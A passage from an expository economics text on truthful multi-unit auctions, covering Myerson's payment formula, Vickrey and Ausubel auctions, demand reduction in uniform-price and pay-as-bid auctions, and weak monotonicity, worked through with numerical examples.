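If $s$ is below $t$, the bracket is never negative, because $r$ is at least $s$. If $s$ is above $t$, the bracket is never positive, but the integral runs from the larger limit to the smaller, which reverses the sign. The integral is therefore never negative in either case, so the bidder gains nothing by lying.

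Archer and Tardos derive the formula with calculus before proving it in general. If $q$ and $p$ are smooth, a bidder with value $t$ chooses the report $s$ that maximises $t\,q(s) - p(s)$. For the honest report to be best, the derivative must be zero at $s = t$, so $p'(t) = t\,q'(t)$. The bidder therefore pays for each small increase in $q$ at a unit price equal to the report where the increase occurs. Increases at reports below the bidder's true value cost less than they are worth to the bidder, and those above it cost more, so an honest bidder buys only the increases worth buying.

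The staircase shows all this on a graph with the report on the horizontal axis and $q$ on the vertical axis. The value of Ann's units to her, $t\,q(t)$, is the area of a rectangle with its corner at the origin. The staircase divides this rectangle into her utility, which is the area below it, and her payment, which is the area above it. At $t = 100$, the rectangle has an area of 165. The area below the staircase is 42.3 for the stretch from 50 to 92.3, where $q$ is 1, plus 12.7 for the stretch from 92.3 to 100, where $q$ is 1.65. Her utility is therefore 55 and her payment is 110. Charging for the slices gives the same payment. The first slice costs $1 \times 50$, and the second costs $0.65 \times 92.3$, or 60.

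Myerson's own version has a weaker condition and a weaker conclusion. There $q$ is the probability of winning, averaged over the rivals' possible values, and truthful bidding is best on average if the rivals are truthful too. Under a rule that meets this condition, a bidder who knows more about the rivals can still gain by lying. Suppose a bidder who reports 60 wins the object only against a weak rival, a bidder who reports 80 wins only against a strong one, and the two kinds of rival are equally likely. Either report wins half the time, so if both cost the same, nobody gains on average by lying. But a bidder with a value of 80 who found out that the rival was weak would report 60.

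Since the allocation rule determines the payments up to a constant, a seller can't raise more money just by changing the payment rule. By the *revenue-equivalence theorem*, two auctions in Myerson's setting bring in the same expected revenue if they assign the object in the same way and leave bidders with the lowest possible values equally well off. A seller who wants more has to change who gets the object, and can use *virtual values* (values less a deduction for lost revenue) to decide how.

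Archer and Tardos state their theorem for agents who do work rather than buy goods, and who each have a private cost per unit of work. They add that the version for buyers also holds. For workers, the load must never rise as the reported cost rises. This version suits an electricity auction, where a generator should never have to produce more because it reported higher costs. The constant in the payment needs more care than it does for buyers. To ensure that no honest worker loses money, the auctioneer has to pay each worker its cost plus the area under its load curve at all higher reports, and that area is infinite unless the load shrinks fast enough as the reported cost rises.

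### Winning or losing outright

The staircase has a single step when a bidder either gets the quantity it wants or gets nothing. Mu'alem and Nisan (2002) study this case in *Truthful Approximation Mechanisms for Restricted Combinatorial Auctions*, assuming that the seller knows what quantity each bidder wants. They call an allocation rule monotone if a winning bidder who raises its report still wins. Given the rivals' reports, each bidder then has a *critical value*, above which its report wins and below which it loses. (The critical value is infinite if no report would win.) They prove that, when losers pay nothing, an auction is truthful if and only if its allocation rule is monotone and each winner pays its critical value.

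A bidder's report affects whether she wins, but not the price she pays if she does. If Ann wants only a pair of units, she wins the pair when she reports more than 110 for it, so she pays 110 whether the pair is worth 111 or 165 to her. If it is worth 105, she could win by exaggerating, but she would pay 110 for it.

When every bidder wants only one unit, each winner would have kept its unit with any bid above the highest losing bid. That bid is therefore every winner's critical value, and it is the price Vickrey recommended for such sales. In general, critical values differ between winners. A seller who has only a computer program for the allocation rule can still find each winner's critical value by binary search, rerunning the program with higher and lower reports for that winner.

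A rule can be monotone in each bidder's own report and still let one bidder's report decide which rival wins. Mu'alem and Nisan describe such a rule with three bidders, $i$, $j$ and $k$, and a fixed number $Y$. If $i$ reports less than $Y$, $j$ wins. If $i$ reports at least $Y$ but less than $2Y$, $k$ wins, and if $i$ reports $2Y$ or more, $i$ wins. A winner never becomes a loser by raising its own report, so charging critical values makes the rule truthful. Bidder $i$ pays $2Y$ when it wins, while $j$ and $k$ pay nothing because their own reports never matter. Yet when $i$'s report rises to $Y$, the winner changes from $j$ to $k$.

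The theorem also assumes that a bidder can misreport only its value. *Strategyproofness and Monotone Allocation of Auction in Social Networks* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) studies sellers who can reach only their own contacts, so other bidders join the auction only if someone invites them. A bidder can then keep competitors away as well as misstate its value. The paper examines an existing auction of this kind with three units for sale, in which one bidder loses at any bid if it invites its neighbour but can win a unit for 6 if it doesn't. Guo and colleagues attribute the failure to the payments. For a given bid, a bidder should pay the least when it invites everyone, whether it wins or loses, and this auction doesn't meet that condition.

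### Lotteries

The theorem also holds for randomized rules if bidders care only about their average utility, with $q$ and the payment replaced by their expected values. Suppose a bidder who wants one unit wins it with probability one half if its report is between 20 and 60, and with certainty if its report is above 60. At a report of 70, its expected payment must be half of 20 plus half of 60, or 40.

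The seller can collect this amount in different ways. It could toss a coin to choose between a price of 20 and a price of 60, and let the bidder buy if its report exceeds that price. Honesty is then best however the coin lands. Or it could charge a flat 10 for the one-half chance, win or lose, and 40 for the certain unit. Honesty is still best on average, but a bidder who pays 10 and gets nothing may regret it. Archer and Tardos use the weaker requirement, that honesty maximises expected utility. In one application, which assigns jobs to machines, they use a lottery only to make each machine's expected load monotone.

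Ann's expected number of units is not enough to tell whether payments can make a rule truthful, because her later units are worth less to her than her first. Suppose a rule gives her one unit for certain if she reports 50, and a 40% chance of three units if she reports 100. Her expected number of units rises from 1 to 1.2, but the expected value of $q$ falls from 1 to 0.78 (40% of 1.95), so no payments can make the rule truthful.

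### Paying for the units rivals lose

Ann's payment of 110 is the sum of 50 and 60, the two rival bids that lose because she takes two units. The proportions in her list cancel out of the payment. If her $k$-th unit is worth $a_k t$ and has to beat a bid of $r$, she wins it when her report of $t$ reaches $r/a_k$. Winning it adds $a_k$ to $q$, so under the formula she pays $a_k \times r/a_k = r$ for it.

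Vickrey proposed this payment twenty years before Myerson's theorem. Without Ann, Bo and Cy would share all four units, which are worth 280 to them. With her they share two, worth 170. Her presence costs them 110, and she pays the seller exactly that. If $W(m)$ is again the highest value the rivals can get from $m$ units, a bidder who wins $k$ of the $K$ units pays

$$W(K) - W(K-k).$$

Vickrey described the charge for each successive unit as the price that would have cleared the market if the buyer had stopped at that unit and everyone else had behaved competitively. If Ann had stopped at one unit, a price of 50 would have been just high enough to leave Bo and Cy wanting only the other three. If she had stopped at two, the price would have been 60.

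| Ann's report | Units | Worth to her | Payment | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 to 92.3 | 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 92.3 to 266.7 | 2 | 165 | 110 | 55 |
| 266.7 to 900 | 3 | 195 | 190 | 5 |
| Above 900 | 4 | 205 | 280 | −75 |

To win a third unit, Ann would have to report more than 266.7. That unit would cost her 80, which is what Cy bid for it, but it is worth only 30 to her, so her utility would fall from 55 to 5. Understating her value can also hurt her, because with a report below 92.3 she would miss a second unit that costs 60 and is worth 65 to her. Any report between 92.3 and 266.7 leaves her utility at 55.

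The seller gives up some revenue to get honest bids. Bo and Cy each win one unit but pay different amounts, because Bo displaces a bid of 50 and Cy a bid of 60. The seller collects 220 in all. Selling all four units at the lowest price that clears the market would bring in 240, if bidders still reported honestly. Vickrey also imagined the agency buying from producers on similar terms, and doubted that it could ever justify the expense.

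No bidder gains by misreporting its own values, but two bidders can gain by acting as one, and Vickrey also saw that this would give firms a reason to merge. Suppose Bo and Cy became one bidder with values of 90, 80, 60 and 50. They would still win two units between them, but they would displace only Ann's bids of 10 and 30, so they would pay 40 instead of 110.

### Full lists of marginal values

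Ann can now report any four marginal values that don't increase from one unit to the next. This gives her far more ways to lie, but a lie can affect her only by changing how many units she wins, because her report can't change her unit prices of 50, 60, 80 and 90.

Her gain from each unit is its true value less its price: 50 for the first, 5 for the second, −50 for the third and −80 for the fourth. The gains fall because her values fall while the prices rise, so she does best by buying every unit with a positive gain and then stopping. If she reports honestly, she wins a unit exactly when its value exceeds its price, so she gets exactly those units. The same argument works whatever Bo and Cy report, so honesty is always a best choice for her.

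Zhang treats this auction as several linked copies of the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins a single object and pays the second-highest bid. If $b_\ell$ is the bid for the $\ell$-th unit, $v_\ell$ its true value and $p_\ell$ its price, the bidder's utility is

$$\sum_{\ell} (v_\ell - p_\ell)\,\mathbf{1}[b_\ell > p_\ell],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Each term is what a bidder with value $v_\ell$ would get from a second-price auction in which the highest rival bid was $p_\ell$. The requirement that the bids must not increase down the list is all that links the copies.

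Zhang works with whole-number bids. Since a tied bid loses, raising the bid for a unit worth $v_\ell$ from $b$ to $b+1$ changes the bidder's payoff only if the price is exactly $b$, and the change is $v_\ell - b$. So the increase can help if the bid is below the unit's value and can hurt if the bid is above it. A bidder can find the truthful list of bids by changing bids one step at a time, without comparing lists that are far apart.

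The link between the copies sometimes determines the order of the steps. If Ann has bid 50 for each of her first two units, she can't raise only the second bid, because it would then exceed the first. She can raise the first and then the second. Zhang proves that a bidder who isn't yet honest always has a permitted step to a new list that is never worse and is sometimes better.

The unit-by-unit proof relies on diminishing values, but truthfulness does not. With Vickrey's payment, Ann's utility from $k$ units is

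$$V(k) - \big[W(K) - W(K-k)\big] = \big[V(k) + W(K-k)\big] - W(K).$$

The last term doesn't depend on the bidder's report. The bracket before it is the total value of the division, calculated from her true values and her rivals' reported ones. The seller maximises the same total, but with her reported values in place of her true ones. If she reports honestly, the seller therefore chooses the division that maximises her utility, and she can't do better with any other report.

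This argument holds even where rival monotonicity fails. In the earlier example, bidder A would pay 10 for a pair of units and nothing for one, while bidders B and C value single units at 8 and 3. Without B, the other two could get a total value of 10 from both units. When B takes one, they get 3, so B pays 7, which is also B's critical value. C pays 2, because the others would get 10 without C and get 8 with C. All three bidders have reason to bid truthfully, even though raising B's report above 7 gives C a unit.

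### Ausubel's ascending auction

Ausubel's ascending auction reaches the same allocation and payments without sealed lists. As the price rises, bidders may reduce their demands but may not increase them. A bidder *clinches* units whenever its rivals' demands add up to less than the supply, because the rivals can no longer stop it from winning the difference. It buys those units at the current price.

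With Ann, Bo and Cy bidding honestly, the last part of the auction goes as follows.

| Price | Ann wants | Bo wants | Cy wants | Units clinched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 2 | 2 | None |
| 50 | 2 | 2 | 1 | One by Ann, one by Bo |
| 60 | 2 | 1 | 1 | One by Ann, one by Cy |

When the price reaches 50, Cy reduces demand by one unit. Ann and Bo each clinch a unit, because each one's rivals now want only three of the four units. Cy clinches nothing, because Ann and Bo still want all four between them. At 60, Bo reduces demand by one unit, and total demand equals supply, so Ann clinches a second unit and Cy clinches one. Ann pays 50 for her first unit and 60 for her second, Bo pays 50, and Cy pays 60, the same as in Vickrey's sealed auction.

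In symbols, let $x_j(p)$ be what bidder $j$ wants at price $p$. Up to the close of the auction, bidder $i$ has clinched

$$C_i(p) = \max\Big(0,\; K - \sum_{j \ne i} x_j(p)\Big)$$

units, and its total payment is $\int p \, dC_i(p)$, meaning that it pays for each unit at the price where it clinched it. Myerson's formula has the same shape when $p(0)$ is zero, because integration by parts turns it into $\int s \, dq(s)$. In one case the clock finds the prices by going through the rivals' demands, and in the other the formula finds them by going through the bidder's possible reports.

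A bidder's demand for a last unit affects whether it gets that unit, but not what it pays for the units it has already clinched. So Ann has no reason to hold back her demand to keep the price down. Ausubel proves that honest bidding is an equilibrium at every point in the auction, whatever the bidders' values are. This is slightly weaker than dominance, because a rival who sees Ann's bids can react to them. For instance, Bo could keep demanding three units up to a price of 95 if Ann still demands two at 35, and bid honestly otherwise. Ann would then get a utility of 20 by bidding honestly and 50 by dropping to one unit at 35.

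The clock also keeps part of the winners' values private. The sale ends at 60, and nobody learns how much more Ann would have paid. Ausubel gives the example of a spectrum licence worth \$1 billion to one firm and \$100 million to the next. A sealed second-price auction would reveal the gap. The press could then accuse the government of giving the licence away, a dishonest auctioneer could add a false bid just below \$1 billion, and equipment suppliers would know how much the winner could afford.

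People may also find it easier to see that honest bidding is best when they watch the price rise. Zhang reviews the evidence, which comes from auctions of a single object. Subjects in a 1987 experiment by Kagel, Harstad and Levin bid too high in the sealed second-price auction, and subjects in a 2017 experiment by Li bid more honestly with an ascending clock. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch then had subjects submit a sealed bid and watch a clock act on it. Although they had no further decisions to make, this removed about half of the difference in honest bidding between the sealed auction and a clock auction where bidders see their rivals drop out.

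Unlike Vickrey's sealed payments, the ascending clock auction depends on diminishing marginal values, which Ausubel assumes. Suppose A, B and C bid in the ascending auction for two units, and A values the pair at 10 but a single unit at nothing. At a price of 3, C drops out and B wants only one unit, so A clinches the other and pays 3 for it. Once the price passes 5, A would no longer choose to buy a pair at the current price, but it already owns one unit. If A stops there, it has wasted 3, and if it continues until B drops out at 8, it pays a total of 11 for the pair.

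## Uniform-price and pay-as-bid auctions: units follow bids, but bids do not follow values

Suppose the seller still gives the four units to the four highest bids, but charges every winner the same price per unit, equal to the highest losing bid. This is a *uniform-price auction*. If everyone bids honestly, the highest losing bid is Bo's 60, so Ann pays 120 for two units worth 165 to her and gains 45. If she instead bids 100 for one unit and nothing for the rest, Bo's 60 wins, the highest losing bid falls to Cy's 50, and Ann gains 50 from a single unit.

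Her lower bid cuts the seller's revenue from 240 to 200. It also gives a unit to Bo, who values it at 60, instead of Ann, who values it at 65. The allocation rule is as monotone as it was with Vickrey's payments, but Ann's two units now cost 120 instead of 110, so bidding truthfully is no longer her best choice.

Vickrey recommended a single price only for sales in which each bidder wants at most one unit. List and Lucking-Reiley (2000), in *Demand Reduction in Multiunit Auctions*, report that many economists missed this caveat and recommended uniform prices for Treasury auctions, where bidders want many units. The US Treasury adopted uniform prices for all its marketable securities in 1998. According to Ausubel, Cramton and colleagues (2014), in *Demand Reduction and Inefficiency in Multi-Unit Auctions*, it apparently did so partly because of a revenue result for single objects that does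 not extend to several units.

### What a second unit really costs

If Ann bids nothing for the units she doesn't want, each number of units costs her the following.

| Ann's units | Price per unit | Total payment | Extra cost of the last unit | Value of the last unit | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 2 | 60 | 120 | 70 | 65 | 45 |
| 3 | 80 | 240 | 120 | 30 | −45 |
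| 4 | 90 | 360 | 120 | 10 | −155 |

The second unit costs Ann 60, plus another 10 because buying it raises the price of the first. If she knew the rival bids, she would want the second unit only if it was worth more than 70 to her. A rise in her second value from 65 to 69 would therefore not change how many units she buys.

Economists call this *demand reduction*. A bidder asks for fewer units, or bids less for the later ones, to keep down the price of the units it wins anyway. It has no such reason to lower its bid for the first unit. That bid is its highest, so it can set the price only by being the highest losing bid, and then the bidder wins nothing. Lowering it can therefore lose the bidder a profitable unit but can't reduce the price it pays.

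A bidder usually has to choose its second bid without knowing the others. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Kahn (1998), in *Multi-unit auctions with uniform prices*, work out the trade-off for bidders who want up to two units each. Let $G(c)$ be the probability that a bid of $c$ is high enough to win a second unit, and $H(c)$ the probability that it is high enough to win a first one. With probability $H(c) - G(c)$, a second bid of $c$ loses but sets the price of the first unit. If the second unit is worth $v_2$, raising the bid slightly changes the bidder's expected utility at the rate

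$$(v_2 - c)\,G'(c) \;-\; \big[H(c) - G(c)\big].$$

The first term is the gain from winning a second unit more often, and the second is the cost of paying more for the first. At $c = v_2$ the gain is zero, so the bidder does better with a lower bid if there is any chance of setting the price.

### Bids of zero

Sometimes the best second bid is zero. Take two units and two bidders, each with two possible uses for a unit. The value of each use is an independent draw, uniform between 0 and 1, and a bidder puts its first unit to the better use. Suppose the rival bids its true first value and nothing for a second unit. A second bid of $c$ then wins with probability $c^2$, the chance that both of the rival's draws are below $c$, and otherwise sets the price. The rate of change is

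$$2c\,(v_2 - c) - (1 - c^2).$$

The first term is at most $2c(1-c)$, which is smaller than $(1+c)(1-c)$ for every $c$ below 1. Raising the bid therefore always makes the bidder worse off, so the bidder should bid zero. If both bidders follow this plan, neither gains by changing its own, so the plans form an *equilibrium*. Each bidder gets one unit at a price of zero, whatever their values. For example, a bidder with values of 0.9 and 0.8 gets the same number of units as a rival with values of 0.3 and 0.1.

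Own monotonicity and rival monotonicity both hold in this equilibrium, but only because the allocation never changes. With three or more bidders, the two units go to the two bidders with the highest first values, and a higher second value still doesn't change who gets them.

Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Kahn give a general condition for such equilibria. Let $F$ be the distribution of a bidder's first value and $f$ its density, and suppose there are at least as many bidders as units. Bidding zero for every second unit worth up to $v$ is a best response to rivals who do the same if

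$$(K-1)\,(v - c)\,\frac{f(c)}{1 - F(c)} \;\le\; 1 \quad \text{for all } c < v.$$

With two units, this holds for all values whenever the density never falls as the value rises. With more units, it typically holds only for low values. For example, with three units and first values spread evenly between 0 and 1, it holds for second-unit values up to 0.5.

Second bids do rise with value when there are at least three units and fewer bidders than units, provided that everyone uses the same strategy and avoids *dominated* bids (those that never do better than some other bid and sometimes do worse). With fewer bidders than units, at least one second bid must win. If a range of values led to the same second bid, bidders could tie for the last unit, and either could win the tie by bidding slightly more. When the two bidders in the example compete for three units, in one equilibrium each bids the square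 of its second value, so a second unit worth 0.5 attracts a bid of 0.25. The third unit goes to the bidder who values it more, and only the seller loses from the low bids.

Bids can also jump as values rise. In another of Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Kahn's examples, with two units and lower values more likely than higher ones, a bidder bids zero for a second unit worth up to about 0.93, but about 0.87 for one worth just above that.

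An auction can have several equilibria. Ausubel and colleagues consider two bidders who each value two units equally, at an amount drawn uniformly from 0 to 100. In one equilibrium, both bid their true value for both units, and the seller earns 66.67 on average. In another, both bid zero for a second unit, so the seller earns nothing and the average total value falls from 133.33 to 100. If a second unit is worth even slightly less than the first, bidding true values is no longer an equilibrium.

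### When winners pay their own bids

In a *pay-as-bid auction* the highest bids still win, but each winner pays its own winning bids. A bidder can therefore gain by bidding below its value even on the first unit, as Ann did earlier when she lowered her bids for both of the units she won.

In a pay-as-bid auction, a bid for one unit does not affect the price of another. Each unit adds its value minus its bid, multiplied by the probability of winning it, to the bidder's expected utility. Ausubel and colleagues solve for the equilibrium when two bidders compete for two units, with first values drawn uniformly from 0 to 100 and second values a fixed fraction of the first. If that fraction is one half, a bidder with values of 100 and 50 bids 33.3 for each unit, which is 66.7 below the first value and 16.7 below the second.

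Because bidders shade their first bids more than their second, a unit can go to the bidder who values it less. In the same equilibrium, a bidder with values of 90 and 45 bids about 27.7 for its second unit. A rival that values its first unit at 60 bids about 24.6 for it and loses, so one bidder wins both units when each should get one. Demand reduction in a uniform-price auction has the opposite effect and splits the units too evenly.

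A higher value may also leave pay-as-bid bids unchanged. In *Partial identification and testable restrictions in multi-unit auctions*, McAdams (2008) gives an example with two units in which the rival bids $2x$ for its first unit and $x$ for its second, with $x$ drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. A bidder who values each unit at 5 should bid 1.5 for both. A bid of 1 would win it one unit for certain, but it bids more for the first unit because its second bid can't exceed its first. If the first unit is still worth 5 but the second is worth anything from 2 to 4, the bidder's best bids are 1 and 1, so the bids don't reveal where in that range the second value lies.

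### Equilibria in which bids rise with values

In a sealed auction with private values, Ann's rivals don't see her values rise, so the allocation can change only through her own bids. If she lowers none of them, she can't lose units and her rivals can't gain any. Both properties therefore hold for values as well as bids in a *monotone equilibrium*, in which a bidder whose values rise never lowers any of its bids.

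McAdams, in *Isotone equilibrium in games of incomplete information*, proved that the uniform-price auction has such an equilibrium when bidders' private information is independent. He, Sun and Xu (2026), in *Monotone Equilibrium, Admissibility and Perfection*, restate the two facts the proof uses: raising a bid never takes a unit from the bidder or gives one to a rival, and a bidder with a higher value gains more from the resulting change in allocation. So if raising a bid is worthwhile at a low value, it is also worthwhile at a higher one.

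The other fact is that combining two lists of bids, once by taking the higher bid in each place and once by taking the lower, always produces the same two outcomes as the original lists. Suppose Ann bids either (100, 0) or (70, 65), leaving out the last two units. The first list wins her one unit at 50, and the second wins her two at 60. Taking the higher bids gives (100, 65), which also wins two at 60, and taking the lower ones gives (70, 0), which also wins one at 50. A reason to raise one bid is therefore never a reason to lower another.

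McAdams (2006), in *Monotone equilibrium in multi-unit auctions*, proved that uniform-price and pay-as-bid auctions both have monotone equilibria if bidders are risk neutral and have independent information. He also proved that every non-monotone equilibrium leads to the same allocations and expected payments as some monotone one.

In a monotone equilibrium, values may still have no effect on who gets the units. For example, a uniform-price auction always has an equilibrium in which one bidder bids very high for every unit and everyone else bids zero, whatever their values. This equilibrium is monotone because nobody's bids fall as their values rise. He and colleagues strengthen the existence result to exclude such equilibria, proving that the uniform-price auction has a monotone equilibrium that contains no dominated bids and survives small mistakes by the other bidders. Their proof covers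 risk-neutral bidders with independent information who bid in discrete price steps. Bidding zero for a second unit is not dominated, however, so excluding dominated bids does not exclude demand reduction.

A different uniform-price rule can make bids follow values more regularly. *Uniform-Price Auctions with a Last Accepted Bid Pricing Rule* (2020) studies auctions where winners pay the lowest winning bid instead of the highest losing one. Under a restriction on total demand, the only equilibrium has the same bids as a first-price auction of a single unit.

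### Higher values, lower bids

McAdams (2007), in *On the failure of monotonicity in uniform-price auctions*, showed that a bidder with strictly higher values for every unit may bid strictly less for some of them if bidders' information is not independent or they are risk-averse. This can happen even in an equilibrium without dominated bids.

He and colleagues adapt one of his examples. Bidder 1 values each of two units at $t_1$, and bidder 2 wants a single unit worth $t_2$. Half the time, $t_1$ is between 2 and 3 and $t_2$ is between 0 and 1. Otherwise, $t_1$ is between 3 and 4 and $t_2$ is between 4 and 5. If bidder 1's value is 2.5, it knows that its rival's value is at most 1, so a second unit is cheap and worth bidding for. If its value is 3.5, it knows that its rival's value is at least 4, so a second bid would mostly raise the price of its first unit. Bidder 1 could therefore win fewer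 units with the higher value against the same rival bid. He and colleagues prove that this auction has no monotone equilibrium of their stronger kind.

In the example with risk aversion, a bidder gains nothing from surplus above 4.5. If it values each unit at 3, one free unit gives it a surplus of 3, and two units at a price of 1 each give it 4. If it values each unit at 5, one free unit already gives it more than 4.5, so it has no reason to bid for another.

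Reny (2011), in *On the Existence of Monotone Pure-Strategy Equilibria in Bayesian Games*, recovered a monotone equilibrium for risk-averse bidders by changing what counts as a higher list of values. Each later value must rise by at least $\alpha$ times the total rise in the values before it, where $\alpha$ is zero for a risk-neutral bidder and grows with risk aversion. A bidder whose first value rises a lot and whose second rises a little no longer counts as having higher values, so its second bid can fall without violating monotonicity.

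### Many units and one-unit bidders

When each bidder wants only one unit, demand reduction can't arise, but pay-as-bid auctions can still misallocate units. Bidders who face different competition shade their bids by different amounts, so a bidder with a higher value may lose to one with a lower value. Hartline, Shah and von Allmen (2026), in *Robust Analysis of First-Price Auctions with Large Supply*, prove that the loss from such misallocation vanishes as the number of units grows. They assume that values are independent and bounded, and that no bidder's value is too unlikely to fall in any part of the range.

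The proof shows that the lowest winning bid becomes predictable as the number of units, $K$, grows. If it stayed uncertain over some interval of bids, a fixed share of bidders would have values that made it profitable to bid in that interval. But the interval that almost certainly contains the lowest winning bid can hold only slightly more than about $\sqrt{K}$ bids on average, which is too few when $K$ is large. The lowest winning bid must therefore converge to a single number, which acts like a posted price.

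Jeroen Swinkels had already shown in 1999 that the loss vanishes in exact equilibria. Hartline and colleagues also cover bidders who come only within $\epsilon$ of their best possible utility, and show that the share of total value lost in the limit is at most a constant times $\epsilon \log(1/\epsilon)$. They also extend known monotonicity properties of single-unit equilibria to any number of units.

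### What bidders do in experiments

John Kagel and Dan Levin tested demand reduction in a laboratory experiment, described by List and Lucking-Reiley, in which one person who wanted two units bid against computer bidders who wanted one each. Under uniform pricing, people bid less for their second unit than it was worth to them, and less than people bid for it in Ausubel's ascending auction. In the sealed uniform-price auction, they also bid more for both units than theory predicts, even though the instructions told them that bidding above value could never raise their profits. When the uniform price rose on a clock, the overbidding disappeared and demand reduction became more pronounced. Ausubel's auction was more efficient than the sealed uniform-price auction but raised less revenue.

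List and Lucking-Reiley studied this question at a sportscard show in Orlando in June 1998. They ran 164 auctions, each with two identical cards and two bidders. Half used uniform prices and half used Vickrey's payments. Some cards had a book value of \$3 and others about \$70. Each bidder took part only once, submitting two sealed bids after working through a practice sheet. Because they couldn't observe what the cards were worth to each bidder, List and Lucking-Reiley compared average bids between the two formats.

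Second bids were lower under uniform pricing than in the Vickrey auction, as the theory predicts. The effect was large enough that the two bidders won one card each significantly more often. But first bids were significantly higher under uniform pricing, although the theory predicts that first bids equal values in both auctions. Revenue did not differ significantly.

Demand reduction was also common in the ascending auctions that Goeree, Offerman and Sloof ran for *Demand Reduction and Preemptive Bidding in Multiunit License Auctions*. Established bidders could either share the market at low prices by reducing demand or bid aggressively to keep a newcomer out, and both strategies were equilibria.

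More competition weakens the incentive to reduce demand, because a bidder's own second bid is less likely to set the price. Reiley, List and Engelbrecht-Wiggans (2004), in *Demand reduction in multi-unit auctions with varying numbers of bidders*, sold dozens of baseball cards under both payment rules and varied the number of bidders. Demand reduction became much smaller and harder to detect as the number of bidders grew. But a few bidders can still have considerable influence on the price in a market with many participants. In US Treasury auctions, Ausubel and colleagues note, the five largest bidders typically buy nearly half of an issue.

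## Several private numbers: the condition on marginal values

Suppose a seller gives Ann two units when she reports (120, 55, 30, 10) but only one when she reports (100, 65, 30, 10), while Bo's and Cy's reports stay the same. Own monotonicity allows this, because neither list is higher than the other, but no payments can make the rule truthful. To keep Ann honest, the extra charge for a second unit would have to be at most 55 when the unit is worth 55 to her and at least 65 when it is worth 65. (The charge can't depend on which list she sends. If two lists won the same number of units at different prices, she would always send the cheaper one.)

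The rule gives Ann the second unit when it is worth less to her and withholds it when it is worth more. Bikhchandani and colleagues exclude such rules with a condition they call *non-decreasing in marginal utilities*. If one report wins more units than another, the extra units must be worth at least as much under the report that wins them. Hold the rivals' reports fixed, and suppose the list $v$ wins $k$ units and the list $v'$ wins $k' > k$. The condition is then

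$$v'_{k+1} + \dots + v'_{k'} \;\ge\; v_{k+1} + \dots + v_{k'}.$$

This is *weak monotonicity* for identical units. The general version applies to any kind of outcome: if a new report changes a bidder's allocation, the new allocation must have gained at least as much value as the old one between the two reports. With $V$ and $V'$ for the bidder's total values under the two lists, it reads

$$V'(k') - V(k') \;\ge\; V'(k) - V(k).$$

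The earlier proof that an efficient seller never takes units from Ann when her marginal values rise also establishes this inequality. The efficient rule is therefore weakly monotone, whether or not marginal values diminish.

Every truthful auction must satisfy the condition. Let $p$ and $p'$ be the payments for $k$ and $k'$ units. Honesty has to be best under both lists, so

$$V(k) - p \ge V(k') - p' \quad\text{and}\quad V'(k') - p' \ge V'(k) - p.$$

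Rearranging the two inequalities gives

$$V'(k') - V'(k) \;\ge\; p' - p \;\ge\; V(k') - V(k).$$

The extra payment must lie between the values of the extra units under the two lists, and weak monotonicity ensures that this range is not empty. The proof does not require the units to be identical.

The condition also shows which changes in a report can affect how many units a bidder wins. Suppose a bidder wins two units. If its second value rises and its first stays the same, it must still win at least two, whatever happens to its later values. If its third value falls and its later values stay the same, it can win at most two, whatever happens to its first two values. For example, if Ann wins two units with (100, 65, 30, 10), she must also win exactly two with (100, 70, 25, 10).

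### Why own monotonicity is not enough

Weak monotonicity implies own monotonicity, apart from ties, by the same reasoning as for the efficient seller. If a bidder loses units when its report changes, those units must have been worth at least as much to it under the old report as under the new one, which is impossible if the value of those units has gone up.

The converse already fails with two units. Suppose a rule always gives a bidder one unit, and gives it a second if its value for the *first* is more than 80. Raising the bidder's values never takes a unit away, so own monotonicity holds. But a bidder who reports (85, 10) gets two units, and one who reports (75, 60) gets one. No extra charge for the second unit keeps the bidder honest in both cases, because it would have to be at most 10 when the true values are (85, 10) and at least 60 when they are (75, 60).

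The seller can repair this rule only by using the second value instead. If a bidder always gets at least one unit, weak monotonicity requires her second value whenever she gets two units to be at least as high as whenever she gets one. So the second value must have a cut-off, which is the price of the second unit, and the first value can matter only when the second is exactly at the cut-off.

*Supplement to "Weak Monotonicity Characterizes Deterministic Dominant-Strategy Implementation"* (Bikhchandani, Chatterji and colleagues, 2006) gives a more extreme example. A bidder gets nothing if its first and third units are both worth zero, and otherwise gets three units. This rule also satisfies own monotonicity. But a bidder with values of (0, 1, 0) gets nothing, while one with (0.01, 0, 0) gets all three units. The three units have to be free, because a bidder who values them at almost nothing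 in total must be willing to pay the price. The bidder with (0, 1, 0) will then pretend that its first unit is worth something.

The supplement also uses weak monotonicity to test a rule associated with the philosopher John Rawls, which maximizes the value received by the worst-off person. Two people each get one of two different objects. The first values them at 4 and 10, and the second values them at 1 and 2. The rule gives the first person the object they value at 4, because the second would otherwise get only 1. If the first person's values fall to 0.5 and 2, the rule gives them the other object instead. They get the better object when its advantage to them is 1.5 but not when it is 6. This violates weak monotonicity, so no payments can make honest reporting best for them in both cases.

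With identical units, the same rule can violate even own monotonicity. If the seller has four units, and Ann, Bo and Cy value their first units at 100, 90 and 80, the seller gives each bidder one unit and gives the fourth to Cy, who would otherwise be worst off. If Cy's first value rises to 95, Bo would be worst off instead, so Cy loses the fourth unit to Bo.

### Where the unit prices come from

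Even if a rule passes the test for every pair of reports, the seller still needs a single set of payments that works for all reports to make the auction truthful. For two units, Bikhchandani and colleagues use a picture to show how to find these payments.

Suppose a bidder's two marginal values can each be anything from 0 to 100. Plot each possible list as a point in a square, with the first value on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis. For given rival reports, the allocation rule divides the square into regions where the bidder gets zero, one and two units. Weak monotonicity places a straight line between each pair of regions:

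| Quantities compared | What must be at least as high for the larger quantity | Boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | The first value | A vertical line at $v_1 = a$ |
| 1 and 2 | The second value | A horizontal line at $v_2 = b$ |
| 0 and 2 | The sum of the two values | A diagonal line at $v_1 + v_2 = s$ |

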